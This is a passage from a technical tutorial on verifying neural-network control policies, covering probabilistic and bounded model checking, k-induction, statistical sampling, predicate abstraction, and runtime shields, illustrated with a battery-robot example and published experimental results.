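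Without a fixed policy, the model is a Markov decision process, and the probability depends on the choice of actions. A model checker can compute the lowest and highest probabilities over all policies by taking the minimum or maximum over the actions in each state. For the robot with a full battery, the minimum is 0 (run A and C, charge, then run B) and the maximum is 1 (run A, B and C without charging). The trained policy's probability of 0.1 is above the minimum, so a better policy exists.

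Taking the maximum also covers anything the modeller leaves unspecified. If task B needs 5 units with probability 0.1 on warm days and 0.3 on cold days, and the model does not specify the weather, the worst-case probability is 0.3. The policy would then fail a limit of 0.15, although it meets that limit on warm days. Sometimes a modeller knows only a range for a probability. The model checker Storm supports this case too, as Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) explain in their tutorial, *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*.

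### Querying the network as a black box

In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) apply this construction to trained neural networks. Their program queries the network in each reachable state, builds the Markov chain and passes it to Storm. The program never translates the network's weights into constraints, so the method works for networks of any size. It requires finite sets of states and actions, and a policy that depends only on the current state.

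The policies in their experiments are *stochastic*, which means that the network gives each action a probability and the policy picks one at random. The chance in the policy then combines with the chance in the environment:

P(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and P(s, a, s′) is the probability that this action leads to s′. In the paper's example, the policy moves up with probability 0.3 and down with probability 0.7. Moving up leads to cell B with probability 0.2 and to cell C with probability 0.8. Moving down leads to C with probability 0.4 and to D with probability 0.6. The probability of reaching C is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52.

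The researchers tested simplified versions of three games. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road. In Crazy Climber, a player climbs a wall while objects fall. In Avoidance, an agent dodges two moving obstacles on a grid. They compared the full stochastic policy with a shortcut that takes only the most likely action in each state.

| Question | States (likeliest action) | Probability | States (full policy) | Probability | Time (full policy) |
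|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reaches the other side? | 123 | 0.7 | 496 | 0.7 | 11 s |
| Freeway: turns back after entering the road? | 21 | 1.0 | 272 | 1.0 | 6 s |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides? | 8,192 | 0.0 | 40,960 | 1.0 | 1,313 s |
| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps? | 625 | 0.84 | 15,625 | 0.84 | 1,325 s |

In Crazy Climber, the shortcut gives the opposite answer to the full check. This is likely because the question has no time limit. A policy that picks a fatal action once in 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, but it is certain to fail eventually. Engineers therefore have to check the version of the policy they will run. If the final system always takes the most likely action, the relevant result is 0.0.

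*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) argues that building only the reachable states can make checking possible when the full model is too large. Results from the games suggest this depends on the policy. Policies that took only their most likely action reached between 4% and 25% of the states in the full model. The stochastic policies reached all of them, so restricting the model to what those policies could reach removed transitions but no states.

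Building the chain took most of the time. For Crazy Climber, it took about 32 milliseconds per state, whereas building and checking the full model without a policy took 0.4 seconds in total. But the full model cannot replace the policy's own chain. Checking it gave a probability of 1.0 for all four questions, because the result shows only what some policy could do.

The tool COOL-MC, which connects trained policies with Storm, has since been used on problems closer to scheduling. *COOL-MC* (2026) applies it to policies that plan maintenance for a network of bridges.

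### Bounded model checking

Many schedulers and controllers take real numbers as inputs, such as delays or the share of a processor in use. They can therefore have infinitely many states, and no program can list them all. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) presents whiRL, a tool that handles this with *bounded model checking*, in which a solver searches for a bad run of a fixed length.

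The user describes the start states with a condition I, the possible transitions with a condition T and the bad states with a condition B. For runs of k states, whiRL asks whether any states x₁, …, xₖ satisfy

I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (B(x₁) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ)),

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The tool places k copies of the network side by side, links each copy's output to the next copy's input and passes the result to the verifier Marabou.

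Suppose task B may use 5 units and the robot starts with a full battery. For k = 2, there is no violation, because the charges are 10 and 5. For k = 3, the solver finds a violation in the run 10, 5, 0. A search that stops at k = 2 misses it, so finding no violation only covers runs up to the chosen length. The multi-step check of the Decima scheduler, which looked five decisions ahead, has the same limitation.

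A counterexample to a liveness property is an infinite run, which a loop can represent. The solver searches for a run that returns to an earlier state without passing through a good state. For example, if a faulty policy tells a robot to charge when its battery is already full, the state does not change and the robot stays on its charger forever. This method fails if the state contains a counter, because then no state repeats. whiRL can instead check whether a good state occurs within a set number of steps.

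Longer runs quickly become expensive, because k copies of a network with n neurons raise the worst case from 2ⁿ to 2ᵏⁿ.

### The DeepRM job scheduler

DeepRM uses a network of only 20 neurons to assign processor time and memory in a computing cluster. At each step, it either starts a queued job or waits. Eliyahu and colleagues considered a cluster with 10 units of processor capacity and 10 units of memory. A small job needs one unit of each for one time step, and a large job needs the whole cluster for 20 time steps.

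| Situation | Required decision | Verdict | Run length | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the capacity is free, five small jobs wait | Start a job | Violated | k = 1 | Several seconds |
| All capacity is free, one large job waits | Start the job | Proved | k = 1 | Several seconds |
| No capacity is free, five small jobs wait | Wait | Violated | k = 1 | Several seconds |
| No capacity is free, five large jobs wait | Wait | Violated | k = 1 | Several seconds |

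The 2021 paper attributes the proof to the first property in its list but describes the second. The number is probably a mistake, because *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (Kazak, Barrett and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study of the same four properties, also proved only the one about a single large job. The run length for the proof is also inferred, since the 2021 paper states k = 1 only for the violations. However, one decision is enough for the proof because the property concerns a single input and the network's response to it.

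For the same reason, all four results concern a single step, although whiRL can check longer runs. The counterexamples are individual inputs and do not show how the cluster would reach those situations. The proof covers any run in which the described situation arises, but it does not show what happens to the other jobs over time. Kazak and colleagues mention the requirement that every job eventually run as an example of a liveness property, but they did not test it on DeepRM.

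The violations also differ in severity. Waiting while half the cluster is idle wastes capacity. Starting a job without free capacity could be worse, but a filter like the one in Google's Borg would remove such jobs from the list before the network chooses. Eliyahu and colleagues warn that some of the systems they studied include checks that override the network. They trained a variant of DeepRM that always makes the same decision for the same input, whereas the original picks at random.

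Kazak and colleagues found that some errors may come from DeepRM's representation of the cluster as an image, in which infinitely many pixel values can describe the same processor load. Some of these values exist only to make the image readable for people, but changing them could lead the network to a bad decision even if all other inputs stayed the same. A solver that searches the whole permitted range reveals this problem, while a test on typical images probably would not.

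The other two case studies required longer runs. Aurora decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. One requirement is that it must eventually slow down if many packets keep getting lost. Eliyahu and colleagues found no violation up to k = 8. The queries took seconds up to k = 3, minutes up to k = 6 and hours for k = 7 and 8. Those for k = 9 and 10 did not finish within 24 hours. Pensieve chooses the resolution of streamed video. For every k from 2 to 8, whiRL found a video for which Pensieve would choose the lowest resolution for every segment after the first, despite a fast connection.

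More training did not correct the errors. The researchers checked Aurora after each of seven training episodes. The properties that the final network satisfied already held after the first episode, and the others never held. The researchers suspect that the reward penalized some kinds of bad behaviour heavily but not others.

### From bounded checks to proofs by induction

Bounded model checking cannot show that Aurora will slow down in runs longer than eight states. *k-induction* can close this gap. To prove a safety property, a solver has to establish two facts:

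- **Base case:** the first k states of every run from a permitted start state are safe.
- **Induction step:** whenever k safe states follow one another anywhere in the model, the next state is safe too.

Together they cover runs of any length. The robot's original model, in which task B always uses 4 units, shows how a larger k helps. For k = 1, the induction step fails because a robot with 5 units and task C outstanding is in a safe state, but its next state is unsafe. For k = 2, the solver must also find a safe state before this one, and there is none. The policy never runs A or B while C is outstanding, and charging leads to exactly 5 units only from 0, which is unsafe. The induction step therefore holds. The first two charge levels, starting from a full battery, are 10 and 5, so the base case holds as well.

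The proof in the first section needed a hand-written invariant to exclude the states with 5 units and C outstanding, but here the solver excludes them without one.

This does not always work. Suppose the model contains a loop of safe states that no run can reach, and one possible outcome leads from the loop to an unsafe state. Then a sequence of safe states of any length can lead to an unsafe one, so the induction step fails for every k. Someone has to supply an invariant that rules out the loop.

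*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) adds k-induction to whiRL. The extended tool alternates between bounded checking and induction, increasing k by one each time the bounded check finds no violation and induction finds no proof. For liveness, it tries to prove that every sequence of k consecutive states, from any starting state, includes at least one good state. The robot's policy never charges twice in a row, so k = 2 is enough to prove that it keeps making progress while tasks remain.

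Amir and colleagues used k-induction with k = 5 to prove that Aurora eventually slows down under heavy packet loss. The proof took about 4.5 hours and covers infinite runs, whereas the earlier bounded checks had run for hours at k = 7 and 8 without settling the question. The team did not use k-induction on DeepRM.

Another Aurora result is in doubt. Eliyahu and colleagues reported a counterexample, with k = 2, to the requirement that Aurora must eventually send faster when the connection is excellent. Amir and colleagues say they proved this property, also with k = 2, and that they used the earlier formulation. The two results cannot both be right for the same network and formula. One of the encodings may contain a mistake, or the networks may differ.

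If a property fails, the tool can still find a weaker one that holds. Aurora sometimes slows down on an excellent connection, so Amir and colleagues used a binary search to find a limit that the slowdown never exceeds. *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) uses a similar search during training to measure how far a network is from satisfying a property, and adjusts the network's rewards accordingly.

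Yang and colleagues also note that their tool and related ones cannot handle chance in multi-step properties. An engineer can work around this by treating every outcome with a positive probability as possible. The verdict for the robot with an uncertain task B would then be "unsafe", with no indication that the risk is only 0.1.

### Sampling runs instead of exploring all of them

*Statistical model checking* estimates a probability by simulating many runs and counting failures. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) contrasts this with Storm, which calculates the probability from the whole Markov chain, up to a small numerical error.

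The number of runs depends on the precision required, not on the number of states. According to Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, n independent runs give an estimate within ε of the true probability with a confidence of at least 1 − δ if

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a margin of 0.01 and 95% confidence, 18,445 runs are enough, whether the model has 88 states or 10⁸⁸. If the true probability is 0.1, as for the robot with an uncertain task B, the estimate has at least a 95% chance of falling between 0.09 and 0.11.

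Sampling can require more queries to the network than an exhaustive check. In the Avoidance game, 18,445 runs of up to 100 steps could require 1.8 million queries. The exhaustive check needs only 15,625, one for each state, because it reuses each answer for every run that passes through the state. Sampling makes more sense when there are far more states than the simulated runs would visit.

If n runs all succeed, the failure probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that it is below one in a million, an engineer needs about three million runs with no failures. An exhaustive check finds failures rarer than that as easily as common ones.

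A simulation result also applies only to the conditions simulated, including the start states. If the model doesn't specify the weather, the simulator has to choose it somehow, and the estimate reflects that choice instead of the worst case. Every simulated run must stop, so determining whether something ever happens requires an additional argument.

Repeating a test until it succeeds invalidates the stated confidence. Suppose a policy fails once in 1,000 runs on average, and the acceptance test requires 1,000 runs without a failure. The policy passes 37% of the time. Given five attempts, it has about a 90% chance of passing at least once.

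The Freeway experiment shows how far a small sample can be from the calculated value. The chicken earned a reward of 1 for each successful crossing and averaged 0.78 over 100 training episodes, while Storm calculated a success probability of 0.7 for the trained policy. The policy may have changed during those episodes, but even with a fixed policy, the margin of error for 100 runs is about ±0.09.

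### Policies with memory and language-model policies

The methods so far assume that the policy depends only on the current state. If the robot's policy also stores whether the robot has just charged, the same charge level and tasks can lead to two different actions. The program must then include this memory in the state, which doubles the number of states from 88 to 176.

Recurrent neural networks have a much larger memory, a list of numbers called the *hidden state* that is updated at every step. Marzari and colleagues point out that a proof has to cover the hidden states that the policy's own history can produce, instead of single inputs. One approach rounds the hidden state to a finite number of values, but 20 numbers with 10 levels each already give 10²⁰ combinations. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes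 that this approach only works for small networks. Another approach works backwards from the unsafe states, but it assumes that the environment's behaviour is fully known and has no randomness, and it needs too much computation as runs get longer.

For short runs, a program can follow every possible history. If each step has two possible outcomes, 20 steps produce about a million histories. The program can merge runs that reach the same state if the policy has no memory, because those runs then continue in the same way. It generally can't merge them when the policy has memory, so each further step doubles the work.

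A language model can also serve as a policy if it receives a description of the current state and replies with an action. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) uses Storm to check such policies. The model must always choose the same action in the same state, without remembering earlier steps. This excludes agents that keep a conversation history or progress notes, unless those are included in the state.

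Queries to a language model are also slow. At one second per query, querying it once for each of the 40,960 states in the Crazy Climber model would take more than 11 hours. If the language model samples its answers at random, the program needs the probability of each action. Some services return only the chosen text, so the engineer has to estimate these probabilities from repeated queries, and the result is again statistical.

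Engineers can avoid these problems by having the language model write a policy in advance instead of choosing each action itself. The language model is then not involved when the policy runs, so its memory and random choices cannot affect the result. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* checks such policies with the model checker Storm and compares each one with the best probability that any policy could achieve.

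## The cost of large state spaces and the use of abstraction

Exploring every reachable state is easy for one robot with 88 states. But ten such robots acting independently have 88¹⁰ ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁹ joint states, because each state of one robot can occur with any state of the others. Visiting them all at a million per second would take about 880,000 years. Researchers call this growth *state-space explosion*. Faster computers do little to offset it, because a computer 88 times as fast can handle only one more robot in the same time.

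### States, network queries and run length

The number of states is one of three separate factors that make verification harder. Fixing the policy and the start condition often reduces that number sharply. If all ten robots start with a full battery and act in step, they pass through six joint states. If any robot can fall behind the others, every combination of the robots' six individual states becomes possible, for a total of 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. If each robot may also start with anywhere between 6 and 10 units of charge, there are up to 31¹⁰ joint states, or about 8 × 10¹⁴.

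Querying the network adds a separate difficulty. Running a network on one state is quick, but answering a question about a whole set of states is NP-complete and can involve up to 2ⁿ cases for n neurons.

Bounded model checking needs one copy of the network per decision, so the number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the run. The DeepRM scheduler's 20 neurons give about a million cases for one decision and about 10³⁰ for five.

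Verification methods differ in which of these problems they face. A program that lists states individually needs only quick runs of the network, but there may be too many states to list. Bounded model checking avoids the list but needs a lot of computation when the system's runs are long. *Abstraction* groups similar states and treats each group as a single state. Answering one of its queries is harder than running the network on one state, but each query concerns only one decision.

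### Grouping states with predicates

A *predicate* is a condition that is true or false in each state, such as b ≥ 1. *Predicate abstraction* groups all states that satisfy the same predicates from a chosen list into one *abstract state*. One abstract state leads to another if at least one real state in the first group leads to a real state in the second. The result is an over-approximation, so if no abstract path reaches an unsafe state, no real run does either.

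Suppose the robot starts with all three tasks and at least 6 units of charge. To keep the example short, we track the remaining tasks exactly and group only the charge levels. The single predicate b ≥ 1 splits them into two groups, "0" and "1 to 10". The starting group includes a charge of 5, from which the policy runs task C and empties the battery. This is a false alarm because the robot never starts with a charge of 5.

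Adding the predicate b ≥ 6 splits the charge into "0", "1 to 5" and "6 to 10". The robot can now reach seven abstract states:

| Tasks left | Charge | What the policy does | Where this can lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 to 10 | Runs C | A and B left, 1 to 5 |
| A, B | 1 to 5 | Charges, or runs B from 5 | A and B left, 6 to 10; or A left, 1 to 5 |
| A, B | 6 to 10 | Runs B | A left, 1 to 5 or 6 to 10 |
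| A | 1 to 5 | Charges, or runs A from 5 | A left, 6 to 10; or none left, 1 to 5 |
| A | 6 to 10 | Runs A | None left, 1 to 5 or 6 to 10 |
| None | 1 to 5 | Charges, or stops at 5 | None left, 6 to 10 |
| None | 6 to 10 | Stops | End of run |

None of them contains a charge of 0, so the policy is safe for every start at 6 or more.

Exploring the real states from the same start condition visits 31 of them, so the abstraction saves little here. The saving grows if the model measures charge more finely. With charge in hundredths of a unit, the robot has 8,008 states and can reach 3,199 of them from starts above 5 units. The abstraction still needs only seven states, with the predicates b > 0 and b > 5.

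Each added predicate can double the number of abstract states, so k predicates can produce up to 2ᵏ. Many combinations are contradictory (b ≥ 6 cannot be true if b ≥ 1 is false), but the number of consistent ones still tends to grow exponentially with k.

### One copy of the network per query

In 2022, Vinzent and colleagues adapted predicate abstraction to neural policies by including only the transitions that the policy takes. Given two groups of states and an action, a solver looks for a state in the first group where the network picks that action and the action leads to the second group. Each query needs one copy of the network, regardless of how long the policy's runs are.

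Some queries can be answered without the network. For example, running task C from "6 to 10" could lead back to "6 to 10" only if the robot started with at least 11 units, but it has at most 10. The tool tries such quick tests first.

If the network affects the answer to a query, the tool first lets whole-number variables take any real value so that Marabou, a specialized verifier, can handle the query. If there is no real solution, there is no whole-number solution. If Marabou returns a fractional value, such as a charge b of 4.5, the tool reruns the query with b ≤ 4 and with b ≥ 5. Without these shortcuts, the tool rarely finished building an abstraction.

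The 2022 experiments used hand-chosen predicates, and the number of predicates strongly affected the running time. Using few predicates produced large groups of states and hard network queries, while using many produced too many groups. In a block-stacking problem, the fastest set tracked everything except the accumulated cost of moving each block. With enough predicates, checking a policy could take less time than checking the environment model without one, because the policy reaches fewer groups.

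The alternatives did poorly on most of these problems. Listing the reachable states settled a small car-racing task in under a second per policy, but exhausted the 4 gigabytes of memory on every other problem. Within 12 hours, a simple version of bounded model checking covered at most 12 steps on the racing task and at most 7 on the others. With the largest networks, it could not complete one step on the sliding-tile puzzle or the transport problem.

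### Letting the verifier find the predicates

An engineer can't be expected to guess the right predicates for an unfamiliar network. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2023), automated the choice with *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*:

1. Build the abstraction with the current predicates and search for a path from a start state to an unsafe state.
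2. If there is no such path, report that the policy is safe.
3. Otherwise, look for a real run that takes the same actions.
4. If the policy produces this run, report that the policy is unsafe.
5. If not, add predicates that help to rule out the false alarm and return to step 1.

An abstraction can raise a false alarm when its transitions allow a path that the real system cannot take. If b ≥ 1 is the only predicate, the abstraction contains a path on which the robot runs task C first and goes flat, but this never happens when the real robot starts with a charge of 6 or more. The verifier works backwards along the path and finds that the charge must be at least 6 before task C to be at least 1 afterwards. It then automatically adds the missing predicate, b ≥ 6.

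A false alarm can also arise when the policy acts differently in states that the abstraction groups together. Suppose the robot starts with 1 to 4 units and all three tasks, which is safe because the policy charges first. The predicates b ≥ 1 and b ≥ 6 group these starts with 5 units, where the policy runs task C and empties the battery. The verifier may test this path from a start at 2 units. Task C would also empty the battery from there, so the action fits the path, but the policy charges instead.

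*Witness splitting* compares this state with a *witness*, a state in the same group where the network does choose the action. Here the witness is 5 units, so the verifier adds the predicate b < 5, which happens to be the policy's exact threshold, and the next round proves safety. A simpler method, *concretization exclusion*, separates the tested state from all others by adding b ≤ 1 and b ≥ 3. But this leaves 3 and 4 grouped with 5, so the false alarm can occur twice more.

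In a real network, the boundary between two actions usually depends on several variables at once. Witness splitting approximates this boundary with conditions on one variable at a time, so it may need many rounds.

In step 3, the verifier also takes a shortcut by testing only one real run per round, running the network on each of that run's states. A complete test would need a copy of the network for every step, which would again make long runs hard to verify. The shortcut can miss a real violation at first. For example, if the robot may start with 1 to 5 units, the verifier might test a start at 2 and dismiss the alarm, even though a start at 5 fails. Later rounds separate 5 from the other values and reveal the violation. Vinzent and colleagues prove that the procedure always reaches a verdict, because each round separates states that were grouped together and there are finitely many states.

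Vinzent, Wu and colleagues tried to choose predicates more selectively in *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (2023). If two states differ in both charge and remaining tasks, ordinary witness splitting adds a predicate for each difference, even if only the charge affects the network's decision. Their method identifies variables that can change without altering the decision and leaves them out. It added fewer predicates in response to policy-caused alarms but needed more rounds, and no version was consistently fastest. On nine of the 18 test problems, even choosing at random gave average times of the same order of magnitude as the best method. The researchers suspect that their test problems were too small to show a difference.

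### Which policies the method could verify

The 2023 experiments covered 27 policies, each a network with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. In the blocks problems, a state is unsafe if too many blocks are on the table. The 8-puzzle has forbidden tile positions, and in Transport a truck must not cross a bridge while overloaded. "With costs" means that the policy considers the cost of moves, which rises when a move fails. The table shows the results for witness splitting with a 12-hour limit.

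| Problem | 16 neurons per layer | 32 neurons per layer | 64 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | Safe, 9 s | Safe, 13 s | Safe, 82 s |
| 6 blocks | Safe, 4 min | Safe, 5 min | Safe, 1.6 h |
| 8 blocks | Safe, 8.1 h | No verdict | No verdict |
| 8-puzzle | Unsafe, 5 min | Safe, 11.1 h | Safe, 11.7 h |
| 4 blocks with costs | Safe, 6 min | Safe, 10 min | Safe, 7.0 h |
| 6 blocks with costs | Safe, 40 min | Safe, 22 min | No verdict |
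| 8 blocks with costs | Unsafe, 3 min | No verdict | No verdict |
| 8-puzzle with costs | Unsafe, 2.2 h | No verdict | No verdict |
| Transport | Unsafe, 1 s | Unsafe, 64 s | Unsafe, 1 s |

The tool proved 14 policies safe, found violations in six and ran out of time on seven. Its running time rose steeply with the size of the problem. For the smallest networks without costs, going from four to six blocks multiplied the time by 30, and going from six to eight multiplied it by 114. If the next step also multiplied it by 114, ten blocks would take about 38 days.

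Search order made a large difference. The tool first examines abstract states that match the unsafe condition on the most predicates, so it finds suspicious paths sooner. Without this rule, it solved seven fewer problems.

Vinzent and colleagues compared their tool with several methods in nuXmv, a leading general-purpose model checker, after translating each network into constraints. None of nuXmv's methods proved any policy safe, but together they found all six violations. On three of these, the fastest nuXmv method was 10 to 22 times as fast as witness splitting, but on the three Transport policies it took 11 to 190 times as long. All six violations occur within four steps, which suits methods that search short runs first.

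The comparison shows the value of handling the network separately, but nuXmv was not designed for neural networks. The networks were also small, with at most 128 hidden neurons, whereas the Decima job scheduler's network has thousands of activations.

### Abstraction when outcomes are random

A single bad path proves a policy unsafe if the specification forbids every violation. If the specification allows some risk, such as 15%, a counterexample may need many paths whose probabilities add up to more than that limit. These paths must all start from the same state. Suppose an abstraction contains two failing paths with a probability of 10% each, but one starts with a full battery and the other with 7 units of charge. The risk in the abstraction is then 20%, although no real start state has a risk above 10%.

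In 2026, Vinzent and colleagues extended their method to such problems. Their tool collects failing paths, starting with the most probable, and checks whether enough of them can occur from the same start under the policy. It can also calculate lower and upper bounds on the worst-case risk and narrow the gap between them round by round. Calculating these bounds is often about as fast as checking one fixed limit, but for one policy, confirming that the risk was at most 50% took about 7 minutes on its own and 19 minutes as part of the search for bounds.

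The researchers modified the earlier test problems so that chance could cause harm directly, for example by making blocks fall onto the table. The tool brought the bounds within 5 percentage points of each other on 16 of 32 test cases. In ten of these, the worst-case risk was at least 95%, and the lowest risk among the other six was between 17% and 19%. These figures are weak evidence about policies in normal use, because they assume the worst permitted start state and come from problems that make accidents likely.

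The bounds were less than 30 percentage points apart in five of the 16 unfinished cases, but ran from 10% to 100% in ten. Analysing the counterexamples took more than half of the time in five of the 16, and in six the tool had to collect more than 10,000 paths.

Five general probabilistic model checkers, including Storm, failed on every case except one. Storm solved that one in 180 seconds, while the new tool took less than 80. The researchers translated each network into the model checkers' languages. They did not test the black-box approach of Gross and Spieker, which avoids the translation but still has to list every reachable state.

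### Regions and intervals for continuous states

Speeds, angles and distances can take infinitely many values, so a verifier has to group them. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide the states into boxes that limit each variable to an interval. They split a box until the network chooses the same action throughout each part, then calculate a box that encloses all possible next states. In their experiments, each action had a 20% chance of being carried out twice by mistake.

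They tested a network that balances a pendulum and one that balances a pole on a cart, each with three layers of 64 neurons. Both analyses covered seven steps. The pendulum's abstraction grew to about 225,000 states, and the analyses took roughly 50 and 30 minutes. The method gives an upper bound on the risk for each region of start states. The bound was 0 for part of the pendulum's start region, so an operator could restrict the pendulum to those starts.

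A policy that chooses its actions at random is harder to abstract, because the probability of each action can differ between states in the same box. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, record a range of probabilities for each action and assume the most harmful values in that range. For example, suppose a robot charges with a probability between 0.8 and 0.95 in a box of low-battery states, and failing to charge is always fatal. After two visits to this box, the upper bound on the risk is 1 − 0.8² = 36%. If the robot is in a state where it charges with probability 0.95 both times, the true risk is about 10%.

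Splitting groups narrows the ranges but creates more abstract states. Bacci and Parker also tried octagons, which limit sums and differences of two variables as well as each variable separately. As a shortcut, they sometimes merged a new group into an older one that contained it. The table shows some of their results. Splitting is finer where the permitted range of probabilities is smaller.

| Problem | Steps | Groups | Largest permitted range | Merging | Upper bound on risk | Time |
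|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Boxes | 0.1 | Yes | 63% | 30 min |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Boxes | 0.1 | No | 0.6% | 91 min |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Octagons | 0.1 | Yes | 0% | 33 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | Boxes | 0.5 | Yes | 62% | 29 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | Octagons | 0.33 | No | 3.1% | 152 min |
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | Boxes | 0.5 | Yes | 5.7% | 71 min |

The three results for the ball concern the same policy and start states. The policy's true risk over 20 steps is 0, so the bound of 63% came entirely from the abstraction. The step counts are typically the largest the tool could handle in three hours. For the pendulum, runs with finer splitting and with other shapes ran out of time.

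### Symmetry between identical components

If ten robots are interchangeable, a verifier can record only how many robots are in each of the 88 states, instead of the state of each robot. This reduces the number of joint states from 2.8 × 10¹⁹ to about 1.3 × 10¹³. At a million states per second, checking them all would take about five months instead of 880,000 years.

The reduction is valid only if the robots, their rules and the policy are all symmetric. A single network that controls all ten may treat robot 3 differently from robot 7 because training gave their inputs different weights. A designer can prevent this by using the same weights for every robot. The network then cannot adjust for differences between robots, such as an older battery, unless the model includes battery age in each robot's state. Including it adds states and weakens the reduction.

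### Proving components separately

If ten robots with 88 states each never affect one another, a verifier can check them one at a time, which takes 880 states instead of 2.8 × 10¹⁹. If the robots are also identical, checking the 88 states of one is enough. *Assume-guarantee reasoning* extends this idea to components that interact. The verifier proves a property of each component under an assumption about the others, then proves that the others satisfy the assumption.

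Suppose the robots share chargers and waiting uses 1 unit per step. After tasks C and B, a robot that began with a full battery has 1 unit left and cannot wait at all. An engineer can prove that each robot is safe on the assumption that a charger is free whenever the robot needs one, but must then prove that the charging system meets this assumption. If the system considers only which of the ten robots are asking for a charger, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to check. With two chargers, the assumption fails when three robots ask at once, so the engineer also needs a timetable that prevents more than two from asking at the same time.

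Someone has to find a suitable assumption, and one that is too strong can make a safe system fail the check. For instance, a robot with 3 units left could safely wait two steps, but the assumption above requires a free charger immediately.

Circular assumptions need care. Suppose separate proofs show that each of two robots will eventually move if the other does. Both proofs are correct even if the robots wait for each other forever, so neither robot is guaranteed to move. For safety properties, circular reasoning can work if each component is safe through the next step whenever the other has been safe so far. If both components start safe, it follows by induction that they remain safe at every later step.

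### Training policies that are easier to verify

Designers can also make the policy simpler. In the 2026 experiments by Vinzent and colleagues, smaller networks were much faster to verify but riskier. These are the results for three policies that stack four blocks without considering costs:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Bounds on the worst-case risk | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 37% to 41% | 18 s |
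| 32 | 25% to 27% | 33 s |
| 64 | 17% to 19% | 7,553 s |

Similarly, in the 2023 results for the 8-puzzle without costs, the network with 16 neurons per layer was unsafe, while the two larger ones were safe. There was only one network of each size, so some of these differences may be due to chance in training.

Restricting what a policy considers can also speed up verification. For four blocks and 64 neurons per layer, the policy that ignored costs took 82 seconds to verify, while the one that considered them took seven hours. However, a policy that ignores costs may choose high-cost moves.

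A change that helps training can make verification harder. Some of the 2026 policies had a filter that removed actions that were not allowed in the current state. This filter simplifies learning, but the verifier has to include it in every query. The tool ran out of time on nine of the 13 policies with the filter, but on fewer than half of those without it.

A *decision tree* has no neurons and reaches a decision through a series of simple tests. The robot's policy needs only four: whether the charge is below 5, and whether each of C, B and A is still outstanding. Each path through the tree corresponds to a few simple conditions, which a solver can handle easily. Bacci and Parker cite work that extracts such trees from learned policies and analyses them.

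The proof then applies to the tree, so operators must run the tree instead of the network. A tree may also copy the network poorly or become very large. Suppose x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 99, and a network chooses one action when x ≥ y and another when x < y. The network can compare them with a single subtraction, but a tree that tests one variable at a time needs at least 100 endings for the first action alone. No two of the points (0, 0), (1, 1), …, (99, 99) can share an ending, because any ending that covers two of them also covers a point where x < y.

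### What a timeout means

A verifier that runs out of time has neither proved the policy safe nor found a violation, and whether it finishes can depend on chance. In 2023, the tool reached no verdict on the policy with 32 neurons per layer for eight blocks without costs. Vinzent and colleagues later ran the same method on that policy ten times with different random choices. Their reported average time implies that one run finished, after roughly six hours, and it proved the policy safe. Rerunning a sound verifier is legitimate, unlike rerunning a random test until it passes, because one completed proof is enough.

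The solved cases are also a poor guide to the unsolved ones, which have larger networks or harder problems and may differ in safety for the same reasons. Of the 20 policies with a verdict in 2023, 14 were safe, but this does not imply that about 70% of the other seven are safe.

Unfinished runs can still yield partial results. A bounded search that stops after seven steps has ruled out violations within those steps. In the 2022 experiments, Vinzent and colleagues proved 4,839 of 4,900 abstract start states safe for the 8-puzzle, so an operator could use the policy from those starts and exclude the other 61. Bounds from 10% to 100% show that a policy fails a limit of 5%, although they do not settle whether it meets a limit of 20%.

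If the upper bound on risk exceeds the permitted limit, the result is inconclusive unless the lower bound exceeds it too. The bouncing-ball policy would have failed a 1% limit with boxes and merging, but it passed with octagons three minutes later. An engineer who gets an inconclusive result can try a finer abstraction, a narrower start condition or a simpler policy, but the policy remains unverified until one of these produces a proof.

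## Blocking unsafe actions while the system runs

An operator can use an unverified policy safely if a shield checks each action before the robot carries it out. A program computes the shield in advance from the environment model and the safety rule, without analysing the neural network.

### Computing a shield

A shield rests on a *safe set*, the states from which the robot can avoid a violation forever, whatever outcomes its actions have. A program computes it as follows:

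1. Start with all states that satisfy the safety rule.
2. Remove every state that has no action whose possible outcomes all lie in the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.
4. In each remaining state, permit exactly the actions whose outcomes all lie in the set.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes this as solving a game against an environment that always picks the worst outcome. The running time grows in proportion to the size of the model.

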